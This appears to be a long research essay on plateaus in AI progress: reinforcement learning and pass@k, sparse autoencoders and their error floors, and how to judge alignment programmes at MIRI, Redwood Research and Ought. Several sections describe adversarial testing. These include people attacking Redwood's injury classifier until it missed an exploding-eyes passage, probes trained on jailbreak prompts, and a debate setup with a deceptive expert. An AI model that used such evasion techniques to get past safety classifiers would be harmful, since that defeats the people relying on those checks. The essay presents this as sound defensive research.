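The conclusion would be less favourable to the network if reinforcement learning could only draw out what the model had already learned in pretraining, because progress would stop once the model used all of it reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current methods had this limit.

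Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but pass@128 falls from about 96% to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve a problem that the original sometimes solved.

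Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt at problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. By contrast, a model that had learned from a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model whether given few attempts or many.

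Even if the base model sets the limit, trained models were far from it. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement-learning algorithms, and with each one the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have a 12% chance of getting a problem right within 128 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six they could judge. The pattern also held in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

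Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an answer as correct only if its reasoning was also correct. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base at every number of attempts, k, up to 1,024. The result depends on the language model that judged the reasoning, although the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand.

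They also explained how a reward for the final answer alone can improve reasoning. Let c be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning gives the right answer, and β the same chance for faulty reasoning. The average reward over all attempts is cα + (1 − c)β, and the average for attempts with correct reasoning is higher by (1 − c)(α − β). Training favours these attempts whenever α is larger than β. But if every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem.

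In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to solve puzzles in a programming language they had invented, so it could not have seen the solutions before. At first the model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, and ordinary reinforcement learning stalled. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, and after this warm-up rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

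This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a procedure the model could not previously use in practice, but it doesn't show that the procedure had zero probability before training. Even with 12,800 failures in a row, the average success rate could have been around 0.02%. Partial credit also gave the model information that a reward for only complete solutions would not have.

Large gains of this kind seem to be uncommon among publicly released models. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with the reasoning models they started from. When answers had to be short, most of the change in scores came from whether the model finished within the limit. With enough room, the trained models were mainly more reliable on problems their starting models could already solve. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. The starting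 models had already learned to reason from stronger models, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

Zhang and colleagues generated answers with the base model but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. Replacing about 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the accuracy gained from training. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. A small number of changed tokens can still reflect substantial learning, since the trained model has to select the right token at each point.

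The effect also varies by task. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, its coverage at 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51% on a planning puzzle, although coverage usually fell on mathematics itself. They proved that making rare existing strategies more likely can raise coverage without creating new strategies. A rise or fall in coverage is therefore not enough to show whether the model has learned something new.

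On balance, reinforcement learning in these studies mostly made existing abilities more reliable, but it could add usable new ones when the training provided a path to them. The studies used models of up to 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the much larger systems behind the proofs of 2026. For a team facing a plateau, the distinction between new and existing abilities also matters less than it seems. If a base model would produce a particular proof once in 10²⁰ attempts, the proof is out of reach until training makes it more likely, even if the ability technically already existed.

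### Tasks that are hard to check

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, which could explain why progress has been uneven. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

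The evaluation group METR has found a similar difference. It measures how long a task models can complete, based on the time the task takes people, and that length had been doubling every four months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes an update with more tasks that require judgement. The models designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

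Benchmarks may also overstate what models can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths estimated from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' figures. Kruer argues that mathematics is the best case for AI because a theorem is already an exact specification and software can check the proof. In most other fields, writing such a specification can take more effort than doing the work.

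The Remote Labor Index is evidence against a sharp divide, since scores rose about sixteenfold even though the quality of a freelance project depends partly on judgement. But each project comes with a client's brief, whereas a researcher often has to decide which question is worth asking.

The remaining weakness could come from the training signal or from the network, and current scores don't show which. A substitution test could help, in which experts score enough attempts at an open-ended task, such as designing evaluations, to train a model by reinforcement learning. If the model then did well on new examples, the missing signal would have been the limit. If it learned only to please those experts, or did not improve, the cause would remain uncertain, because the experts' scores might have been too few or too inconsistent.

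## Sparse autoencoders as a test case in interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model. From 2023, many of them worked on one tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Their work produced learning curves with fitted floors, which are rare in alignment research, and led to a public argument about whether lowering those curves was worth the effort. The SAEs may have been too small, the researchers may have been wrong about how models store concepts, or they may have been pursuing the wrong goal.

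At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of numbers called its activations. The small model Gemma 2 2B uses 2,304 of them. A single number often responds to many unrelated concepts, so SAE researchers assume that a concept is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across all the numbers. For a word in a French legal text, the activations might be the sum of a large multiple of a "French" direction, a smaller multiple of a "law" direction, and multiples of a few others. There can be far more directions than numbers, as long as only a few are active at once.

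An SAE learns a dictionary of n such directions without labels. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a version whose encoder scores every dictionary entry and keeps only the k highest scores. The decoder then multiplies each remaining direction by its score and adds up the results:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec·z + b

Here x holds the activations, z the scores, x̂ the reconstruction and b a learned offset. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂. Researchers then read the passages that activate an entry of z and try to name its concept.

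At their most ambitious, researchers hoped SAEs would produce a complete list of a model's concepts, which people could search for signs of deception or other dangers. But nobody knows the true list, so researchers can't score an SAE's dictionary against it. Instead, as *SAEBench* (2025) explains, they train SAEs to reconstruct the model's activations accurately with few active entries.

### The fitted floor

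Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 16 million entries on one layer of GPT-4 and fitted the error with

L(n, k) = A(k)·n^(−α(k)) + B(k).

L is the squared error divided by the squared error from always predicting the average activations. The formula is the same power law with a floor, but the exponent α(k) and the floor B(k) depend on k, the number of active entries.

With 50 active entries, the fitted constants are α = 0.18 and a floor of 0.19. At 16 million total entries, the formula gives an error of about 0.27, which is only 0.08 above the floor. Halving that 0.08 would take about 46 times as many entries, or more than 700 million. Raising the number of active entries to 128 lowers the floor only to 0.18 and makes each one harder to explain by simple patterns in the text.

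The fitted floor B(k) is best understood as the level that the error approaches over the widths people can train, rather than a limit that holds at every width. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything with one active entry, because it could have an entry for every possible direction, although such a dictionary would explain nothing. Getting below a nonzero floor may therefore be impractical rather than impossible, but the plateau would still be a wrong-representation plateau.

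Gao and colleagues suggested that part of the activations might be noise. SAEs trained on random noise improved with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on activations of similar size from GPT-2. If the floor were all noise, it would contain no concepts, so a complete list of concepts could still be possible.

A substitution test shows that the total error affects the model's performance. Replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from the largest SAE in the study raised its language-modelling loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a common measure where deleting the activations altogether scores 0%. The test can't show how much of the increase in loss comes from error below the floor.

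### What larger dictionaries leave behind

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map to predict an SAE's error from the original activations. They called the part it could predict linear error and the rest nonlinear error. If an SAE only lacks some directions, much of its error should be linear, and a larger dictionary should reduce it.

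In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant over more than a tenfold increase in width. In other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat, although fewer SAEs were available there to confirm the trend. The tokens that larger SAEs reconstructed poorly were also mostly the same as those for smaller SAEs.

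The researchers then trained a new SAE on each kind of error. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its entries were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, but they fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered directions.

The encoder might also have been choosing the wrong entries from a good dictionary. To check, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of entries. Total error fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. A weak encoder therefore probably did not cause the nonlinear error, at least in the one layer they tested.

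These results are evidence against a simple shortage of dictionary entries, but they don't establish what causes the nonlinear error. It could come from noise or from concepts that don't lie along single directions.

### Concepts on curved surfaces

Some concepts seem to lie on curved shapes. Researchers have found circular patterns for cyclic concepts, possibly including the days of the week. An SAE can approximate a circle by placing many directions around it, and each added direction improves the approximation slightly.

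Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked whether this could use up the dictionary. In their model, the i-th most common concept appears with a probability proportional to i^(−(1+r)), and giving m entries to a concept reduces its loss in proportion to m^(−s). If s is larger than r, the number of concepts that the SAE finds grows in proportion to n. If s is smaller than r, it grows only as

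n^((1+s)/(1+r)).

With r = 0.5 and s = 0.05, for instance, a dictionary ten times larger finds only about five times as many concepts. In one simulation where only the most common concept was curved, an SAE with 100 million entries found just three million concepts. The loss would keep falling, so the learning curve would look healthy even though most new entries went to a concept the SAE had already found.

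It is unknown whether this happens in real models. For hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, the researchers measured an s of about 0.05, which is low enough to cause the problem. But when a concept could also vary in strength, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped falling after about two entries per dimension, so training would not push an SAE to add more. The Gemma SAEs they examined also had few of the nearly identical directions that would suggest crowding.

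In *The Geometric Wall* (May 2026), Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues tested a different effect of curvature. A small patch of a curved surface is nearly flat, so a few directions can approximate it. The error of this flat approximation grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance from the patch's centre. They also measured intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which activations vary near a point. A surface with more dimensions should take more entries to cover.

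The study used 844 publicly released SAEs covering all 68 layers across Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, it estimated how quickly error fell as SAE width increased, with 50 active entries, and compared that rate with the layer's geometry. Curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation in this rate between layers in the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model.

A smooth function of depth fitted the rates even better, at 99% in both models, because curvature and dimension also change with depth. The researchers therefore held out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their rates. Dimension and curvature together gave an R² of 0.83 in the smaller model and 0.96 in the larger one, while the best function of depth gave −0.29 and 0.18. This favours geometry, but polynomials and splines often extrapolate badly, so depth was a weak baseline. After the researchers removed the smooth trend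 with depth, geometry did not predict the remaining variation.

The synthetic experiment is stronger evidence because it varied dimension and curvature independently. Zaher and colleagues generated 150 surfaces with 4 to 16 dimensions, including 13 flat ones, in a 128-dimensional space. They trained SAEs with 32 active entries at each of five widths, from 256 to 4,096, under the same stopping rule. The table covers the 113 curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions and gives the share of variation that each property explains.

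| | Dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of improvement with width | 82% | 9% | 90% |
| Error at the largest width | 23% | 51% | 76% |

Dimension therefore mostly determined how quickly larger dictionaries reduced the error, and curvature mostly determined how much error remained. The SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly. The researchers left out surfaces with six or fewer dimensions because 32 active entries are enough to describe both their flat directions and their bending. Describing a surface with d dimensions this way takes up to d + d(d+1)/2 entries, which is 27 for d = 6 and 35 for d = 7. The Gemma layers for which the researchers could fit an error floor have about 15 to 26 dimensions, so by the same formula they would need between 135 and 377 active entries.

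The evidence for a floor in real models is much weaker. Most layers had SAEs of only two widths, so Zaher and colleagues could fit a floor at only three layers in each model. In both models, the layers with greater curvature and dimension had higher floors. A random ordering of the floors would match the ordering by curvature in both models one time in 36.

These fits also depend on SAEs that may not have finished training. By Gao and colleagues' scaling rule, the SAEs with a million entries needed about 60 billion training tokens but got 16 billion. Undertraining raises a wide SAE's error, which can look like a floor. Undertraining can't explain the synthetic results in the same way, since every width there followed the same rule.

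Zaher and colleagues argue that curvature leaves some error even with unlimited entries. But adding entries can shrink the patches, which also shrinks the error. On a 20-dimensional surface, halving the patches' diameter takes about a million times as many patches, so the error could keep falling very slowly. They are suitably cautious in their conclusion, describing the "geometric wall" as error that extra entries reduce only slowly over the range people can train, and leaving open whether it would persist with unlimited entries.

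### A test by use

None of these curves shows whether an SAE is useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had once made scaling SAEs to larger models one of its two main goals. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team tested whether SAEs helped detect harmful requests to a chatbot.

The researchers' baseline was a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the model's activations with labelled examples. The SAE probes instead used the scores of one or a few dictionary entries. The researchers expected the SAE probes to generalise better, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to depend on accidental patterns in the training data.

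They trained the probes on 4,046 requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some hid a harmful request inside a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training. Others were harmless but looked harmful, such as a request that asked only how many words a harmful passage contained. The main test used 3,850 requests from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the new requests. This score is the chance that a probe rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Probes with a single SAE entry could not fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 entries fit it well and did well on similar requests, but were distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed about half of the gap, so part of the problem was the SAEs' original training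 data.

The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. On familiar requests, it scored only 0.002 lower than a probe trained on the original activations, but on new ones it scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the SAE trained further on chat. The SAE had therefore discarded information that the probe needed for new kinds of request.

SAEs did help in one way. They revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have learned to look for question marks. The researchers removed this clue. Removing it also helped the linear probe and made the comparison slightly harder for SAEs.

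Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, could find such faults with simpler methods. Their SAE probes did not consistently beat ordinary ones under difficult conditions. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, members of that team report that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline. They also warn that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two results aren't fully independent.

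Smith and colleagues also cite negative results from other groups that used SAEs to remove knowledge from models, steer their behaviour or detect deception. One study of biology-related misuse found a slight advantage for SAEs. The DeepMind team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research but did not call SAEs useless. It wrote that "it's extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues", so it would not predict which flaws future SAEs would have.

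### What the probe test could show

Samuel Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs decompose activations well. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. If relying on a few sensible concepts does not help classifiers generalise, the failure is evidence against this use of interpretability in general, but little evidence about SAEs.

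Marks proposed a fairer test in which people read the entries and decide which ones a classifier may use. Marks and colleagues had already used this approach to stop a classifier from relying on gender when predicting people's professions, without needing labelled examples that separated gender from profession. The simple baseline of deleting gendered words later did well on the same task. Marks accepted that this made the task less impressive, but still expected the approach to help where the right data are hard to collect.

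Nanda replied that the decision did not depend on this one experiment. SAEs had failed at several practical tasks and had many known faults and few convincing successes. Nanda would have accepted a slightly worse result than the linear probe's, but thought such a large gap meant that either the SAEs had missed the right concept or harmful intent was not a basic concept in the model. Team members disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment.

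Marks's objection is strong against the sparse probes. Smith and colleagues became unsure whether even an ideal SAE should have beaten a linear probe on new data. The task also left almost no room for improvement, because no method can do much better than 0.999. But the objection doesn't apply to the probe trained on reconstructions. That comparison used the same kind of probe in both cases, so the lower score shows that the SAE lost relevant information.

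The linear probe's success also limits what the SAEs' failure can show about curved concepts. If a single weighted sum separates harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, one direction is enough for this task. The SAEs did not preserve that direction accurately or represent it with its own dictionary entry. A dictionary of curved shapes might therefore lower the reconstruction floor without fixing this problem.

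### New methods and a different goal

Researchers who continued with SAEs changed them in several ways. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries, and each smaller one has to reconstruct the activations by itself. This discourages absorption, in which a specific entry takes over some of the cases that belong to a general one. For example, an entry for words beginning with S might stay inactive on "snake" because the snake entry already covers it. Smith and colleagues thought this fairly small change had brought substantial progress. They also penalised frequent use of entries more heavily, which largely removed those that were active on too many tokens but made reconstruction slightly worse. Both changes keep the assumption that concepts are directions.

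Other proposals would relax that assumption. Engels and colleagues suggested adding a small component that is always active, for parts of the activations that a sparse dictionary struggles to learn. Zaher and colleagues proposed using dictionaries whose directions change from one region of the activation surface to another, and judging a reconstruction by how much it changes the model's predictions. They have not yet tested these ideas on a language model, so their 2026 results support their diagnosis of the problem more than their proposed solutions. They also cite a 2026 study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues of how language models use curved surfaces in a counting task.

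Some researchers changed the goal instead. In the discussion with Marks, one commenter described SAEs as closer to clustering, which groups similar data, than to a method for finding a model's true directions. Marks agreed and had already been using them that way. Marks also acknowledged that anyone hoping for an exhaustive and accurate account of a model probably had to revise their expectations, but thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough interpretability should already be useful.

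Google DeepMind's team later moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, whether with SAEs or other tools. It said it was disappointed by the progress of such work, both its own and other people's. It now starts from a safety problem and chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, such as discovering a hidden goal that researchers have deliberately given a model. It tries simple methods such as prompting and probes first, and develops a more complex method only if those fail.

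### Capacity, the linear assumption or the goal

Larger dictionaries would still find more concepts, since linear error falls as they grow and the widest Gemma SAEs had too little training. Capacity therefore explains part of the reconstruction error. It less convincingly explains the poor results on harmful requests, where further training on chat data helped but did not close the gap. The DeepMind team did not publish a learning curve for that task, so it is unknown how well a much larger SAE trained on much more chat data would do.

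The linear assumption probably causes some of the remaining reconstruction error. The synthetic surfaces show that curvature can cause such error, and the nonlinear error in Gemma's middle layers is consistent with it. But six fitted floors from one family of models can't show how much of the error in language models comes from curvature and how much from noise or undertraining.

The case for changing the goal is stronger because it doesn't depend on knowing what causes the floor. Researchers improved reconstruction for years without clear gains on practical tasks, and an SAE with an infinitely wide dictionary could reach zero error and still be useless. A linear probe is the better tool for a team that wants to detect harmful requests today, but it can't replace an SAE for discovering problems nobody has thought to label. The DeepMind experiment gives little reason to abandon SAEs for that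 purpose.

A substitution test could separate the remaining explanations. A team could train ordinary and curved dictionaries on the same activations with the same budget, at four or more widths, and test both on the same practical tasks. If the curved dictionary's reconstruction error levelled off lower but the dictionary was no more useful on the tasks, the linear assumption would have limited reconstruction, and reconstruction would have been the wrong target. If it was also more useful, the decision to move away from SAEs would be worth reconsidering.

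## Judging alignment research that has no performance curve

Researchers working on sparse autoencoders could at least plot reconstruction error against dictionary size. Much alignment research has no comparable measure to extrapolate when progress slows. A group may spend years looking for a better definition of an agent, or for a way to supervise AI systems, and produce only essays, theorems and a few small experiments.

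### Why a failure does not identify its cause

Failed results are ambiguous too, because of the Duhem problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, since the prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and other theories. A failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. In alignment research, the assumptions might be that the team was competent, that its models were large enough, and that its toy task resembled the real problem.

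A failure can still shift the odds. Suppose an approach succeeds only if the idea is right and the execution is good, and these are independent, with probabilities p and q. After a failure, the probability that the idea is right is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

If p starts at 0.6 and q is 0.5, a failure lowers the probability that the idea is right to 0.43. If q is 0.9, it falls to 0.13. The same failure is much stronger evidence against the idea when the team has good reason to trust its own execution.

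### Lakatos's criterion and Feyerabend's objection

In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a research programme by how it changes over time. He described a programme as a core of ideas that its members protect by adjusting other assumptions. The programme is progressive if these adjustments predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if they only explain failures after the fact.

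In the 1840s, for example, Uranus was off its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws, assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated its position. Astronomers found Neptune within a degree of that position in 1846. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the anomaly with a new theory of gravity. Keeping Newton's laws was equally reasonable both times, and only the search for each planet showed which adjustment was good.

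Paul Feyerabend objected in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970) that Lakatos's criterion sets no time limit. A degenerating programme can recover, so its supporters can always ask for more time. One of Lakatos's own examples recovered this way. In 1815 William Prout proposed that atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight of about 35.5 seemed to refute this for a century, until chemists learned that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with weights close to 35 and 37.

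Lakatos answered that scientists may rationally stay with a degenerating programme if they admit its poor record and accept the risk, and that journals and funders may just as rationally refuse to support them. Feyerabend thought this left the criterion with no force. His objection is fair if the criterion is supposed to tell a scientist when to quit, but a team with a budget or a deadline already has a time limit. It can use Lakatos's criterion to judge how the programme is doing and decide separately whether to continue, perhaps with a stopping rule set in advance.

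A team can turn the criterion into questions about its last year of work:

- What did we predict that someone who rejects our approach would not have expected, and did it happen?
- When something failed, did our response let us predict or do anything new, or did it only explain the failure?
- Did we change the task, the measure or the categories after seeing the results?
- What evidence do we have that our execution was good enough for a failure to count against the idea?
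- Has another approach achieved something that ours was meant to achieve?

### MIRI's search for new foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, announced in *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* that it was starting new research directions alongside its older mathematical work on agents. According to MIRI's *2018 Update*, its most ambitious aim was to find entirely new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that trains neural networks.

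MIRI judged its progress by "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without constantly lapsing into nonsense. Its example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which students can now learn to reason about correctly. Deconfusion is a sensible goal for basic research, but it is hard to score. MIRI acknowledged that its case for progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from concrete demonstrations. It also kept most of its work private by default, so outsiders could not check it.

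The 2018 update made two testable claims. MIRI believed that its new work, unlike the old, would speed up as MIRI added good engineers and mathematicians, and none of the researchers expected the work to die out soon. MIRI's research staff grew from about 11 at the end of 2017 to 19 at the end of 2019, when MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results.

A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Soares could not tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, which is an example of the Duhem problem. MIRI stopped partly because it expected powerful AI fairly soon and the work was moving too slowly to be ready in time.

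The programme had at least one success of the kind Lakatos valued. While working on the new directions, Soares came across a solution to the original form of an older MIRI problem about agents that build successors. But MIRI said only that the paper would come "soon. Or, at least, eventually", so outsiders could not check the result in 2018.

The evidence does not clearly show whether the project stalled because of too little effort or the wrong framing. It stalled even though MIRI's staff grew. This is only slight evidence against a simple shortage of people, because new researchers take time to become useful and not all of them worked on this project. MIRI could not reach the goal by its deadline with the resources it had, but nothing it published shows that the goal was impossible.

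MIRI reported that many people there, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, and that some staff were trying to rescue the work. Researchers elsewhere also continue with the older mathematical programme. *Deconfusion*, an online introduction to that programme, attributes the programme's lack of success to remaining confusion about how to think about the subject. That may be true, but it would explain any failure equally well. The explanation would be more convincing if it came with a prediction of what researchers will be able to do once they are less confused.

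MIRI later gave a much broader verdict. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) that the whole alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI made policy and communications its priorities, partly because politicians and the public had responded better than it expected, but it was still supporting some alignment research at the end of 2024 (MIRI, 2024).

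One staff member dissented in Bourgon's update, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that MIRI should hire more empirical researchers. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from technical work. By 2024 the argument was about where MIRI's effort would do the most good, and neither objection depends on whether the 2017 ideas were sound.

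### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had a much more measurable goal. It wanted a system that continued stories and never, as far as anyone could tell, introduced an injury. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth, and a classifier rejected any proposal in which someone seemed to be injured. To try to make the classifier reliable, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues paid people to find injuries it missed, added those examples to its training data, and repeated the process (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*).

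The attackers first wrote examples by hand, and the team used the language model GPT-3 to paraphrase them. A later tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements. The table compares the classifier trained only on ordinary examples with the one trained on all the attacks.

| | Before the attacks | After training on the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary test data | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
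| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Attackers needed about twice as long but still succeeded. The ordinary test could hardly have shown an improvement, because the first classifier missed only two injuries. A classifier that misses two on average will miss none about 14% of the time by luck, so even a perfect score would have been weak evidence of progress.

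In September 2022, Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, published a retrospective titled *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* under the username dmz (dmz, 2022). After the paper appeared, a colleague used the tool for about 40 minutes and found a passage in which a character's eyes exploded and the character died instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. Ziegler wrote that the project had fallen well short of its goal and that Redwood's first announcement had been too positive.

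Much of the evidence suggested that poor execution caused the failure. With an ordinary cut-off of 50%, the classifier labelled more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted examples as harmless, although most examples of this kind contained injuries. Ziegler thought the models were too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. Redwood updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, so attackers could reuse the same tricks. It also asked them to push the classifier's score as low as possible, which led them to write borderline injuries instead of blatant ones. These faults make q in the formula above low, so the failure is weak evidence against adversarial training in general. Ziegler also concluded that the project had not established a negative result.

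Lakatos's criterion gives a mixed result. Each round of training was a response to known failures, so resistance to a new kind of attack would be a useful sign of progress. Ziegler and colleagues found that classifiers trained only on the handwritten and paraphrased examples were also harder to fool with the tool. But Ziegler later suspected that much of this gain came from the classifiers learning to recognise signs that a text was an attack, and that they had not become more reliable on other texts.

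The task was also badly framed for studying alignment. A classifier could let an injury through simply because it didn't understand the sentence. A larger model would have made fewer such mistakes and probably scored better, but this would have taught Redwood little about systems that understand what people want and do something else. The project needed a new task to serve its purpose, so Ziegler proposed tasks in which only a capable model could cause a catastrophe.

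Redwood stopped because changing the task and the system would have meant almost starting over, and it expected to learn faster from simpler problems. It still considered adversarial training one of the most promising approaches. In the comments on the retrospective, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 recognised the exploding-eyes injury when told to work through the text step by step, which suggested that a more capable model might solve the problem. Redwood replied that the passage had been written to fool a different model. A fair test would measure how long the same tools took to fool GPT-3. Critics elsewhere blamed the framing, because letting attackers write any text made the problem unusually hard.

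### Ought's experiments on splitting up questions

The nonprofit Ought studied factored cognition, the idea that many people who each see a small part of a problem can together solve it. If this works, people might be able to supervise an AI system whose output is too complex for any one of them to check.

Ought first had participants split a task into smaller tasks. Even moderately complex tasks produced enormous trees of subtasks, and in March 2019 Ought switched to splitting up the evaluation of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the new experiment. A judge who could read only 650 characters had to choose between two answers to a question about a music review. Two experts who had read the whole review defended the answers, one honestly and one deceptively. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each question went to a new judge who followed the same procedure.

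Ought had good independent reasons for the switch, since checking an answer is often easier than producing one. But the old problem came back. Twenty-two people worked for more than two months on one tree, which grew to 42 subquestions and never reached an answer. Ought then required the experts to agree to explore only one branch, which let trees finish. Participants still did not discover generally useful strategies, and Ought had not yet shown that the method was reliable.

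The last published experiment, Ought (2020), used a simpler design in which experts wrote true and false claims about film reviews and supported them with arguments. A depth-0 argument was only the claim, a depth-1 argument added quotations, and a depth-2 argument added subclaims, each with quotations. At least four people judged each step without seeing the other steps, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

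Accuracy was 55% at depth 0, 65% at depth 1 and 69% at depth 2. Ought chose the settings for combining judgements separately for each depth, after seeing the data, so these figures are probably too high. Other settings gave between 55% and 67% at depth 2. With 49 arguments, each score has a standard error of about seven points, so the gain from depth 1 to depth 2 could easily be chance.

These three scores are still the start of a learning curve, with depth as the resource. Ought hoped to show that accuracy kept rising with depth, and mentioned depth 5 as a goal. The depth-2 arguments averaged 4.2 steps, so depth-5 arguments with the same branching would average about 155. Judging 49 of them as thoroughly would take about 57,000 judgements, compared with 1,552 at depth 2.

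Requiring every step to pass also makes true claims harder to accept as arguments get deeper. At depth 2, the method accepted only 42% of true claims. If the steps are independent, each step of a true argument passed about 81% of the time. Matching that 42% at depth 5 would require each step to pass 99.4% of the time. Deeper arguments therefore help only if individual steps become much easier or Ought changes the rule for combining them. The experiment does not show whether either is possible.

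Ought ended these experiments around the end of 2019 and built a forecasting tool, Elicit. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) gives a general reason for automating such work: human labour is too expensive to reach the scale Ought wanted. It also lists factored cognition among approaches that were still unproven. In a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), which received no reply there, Wei Dai noted that the results looked inconclusive and asked what the end of the experiments implied for this kind of alignment scheme.

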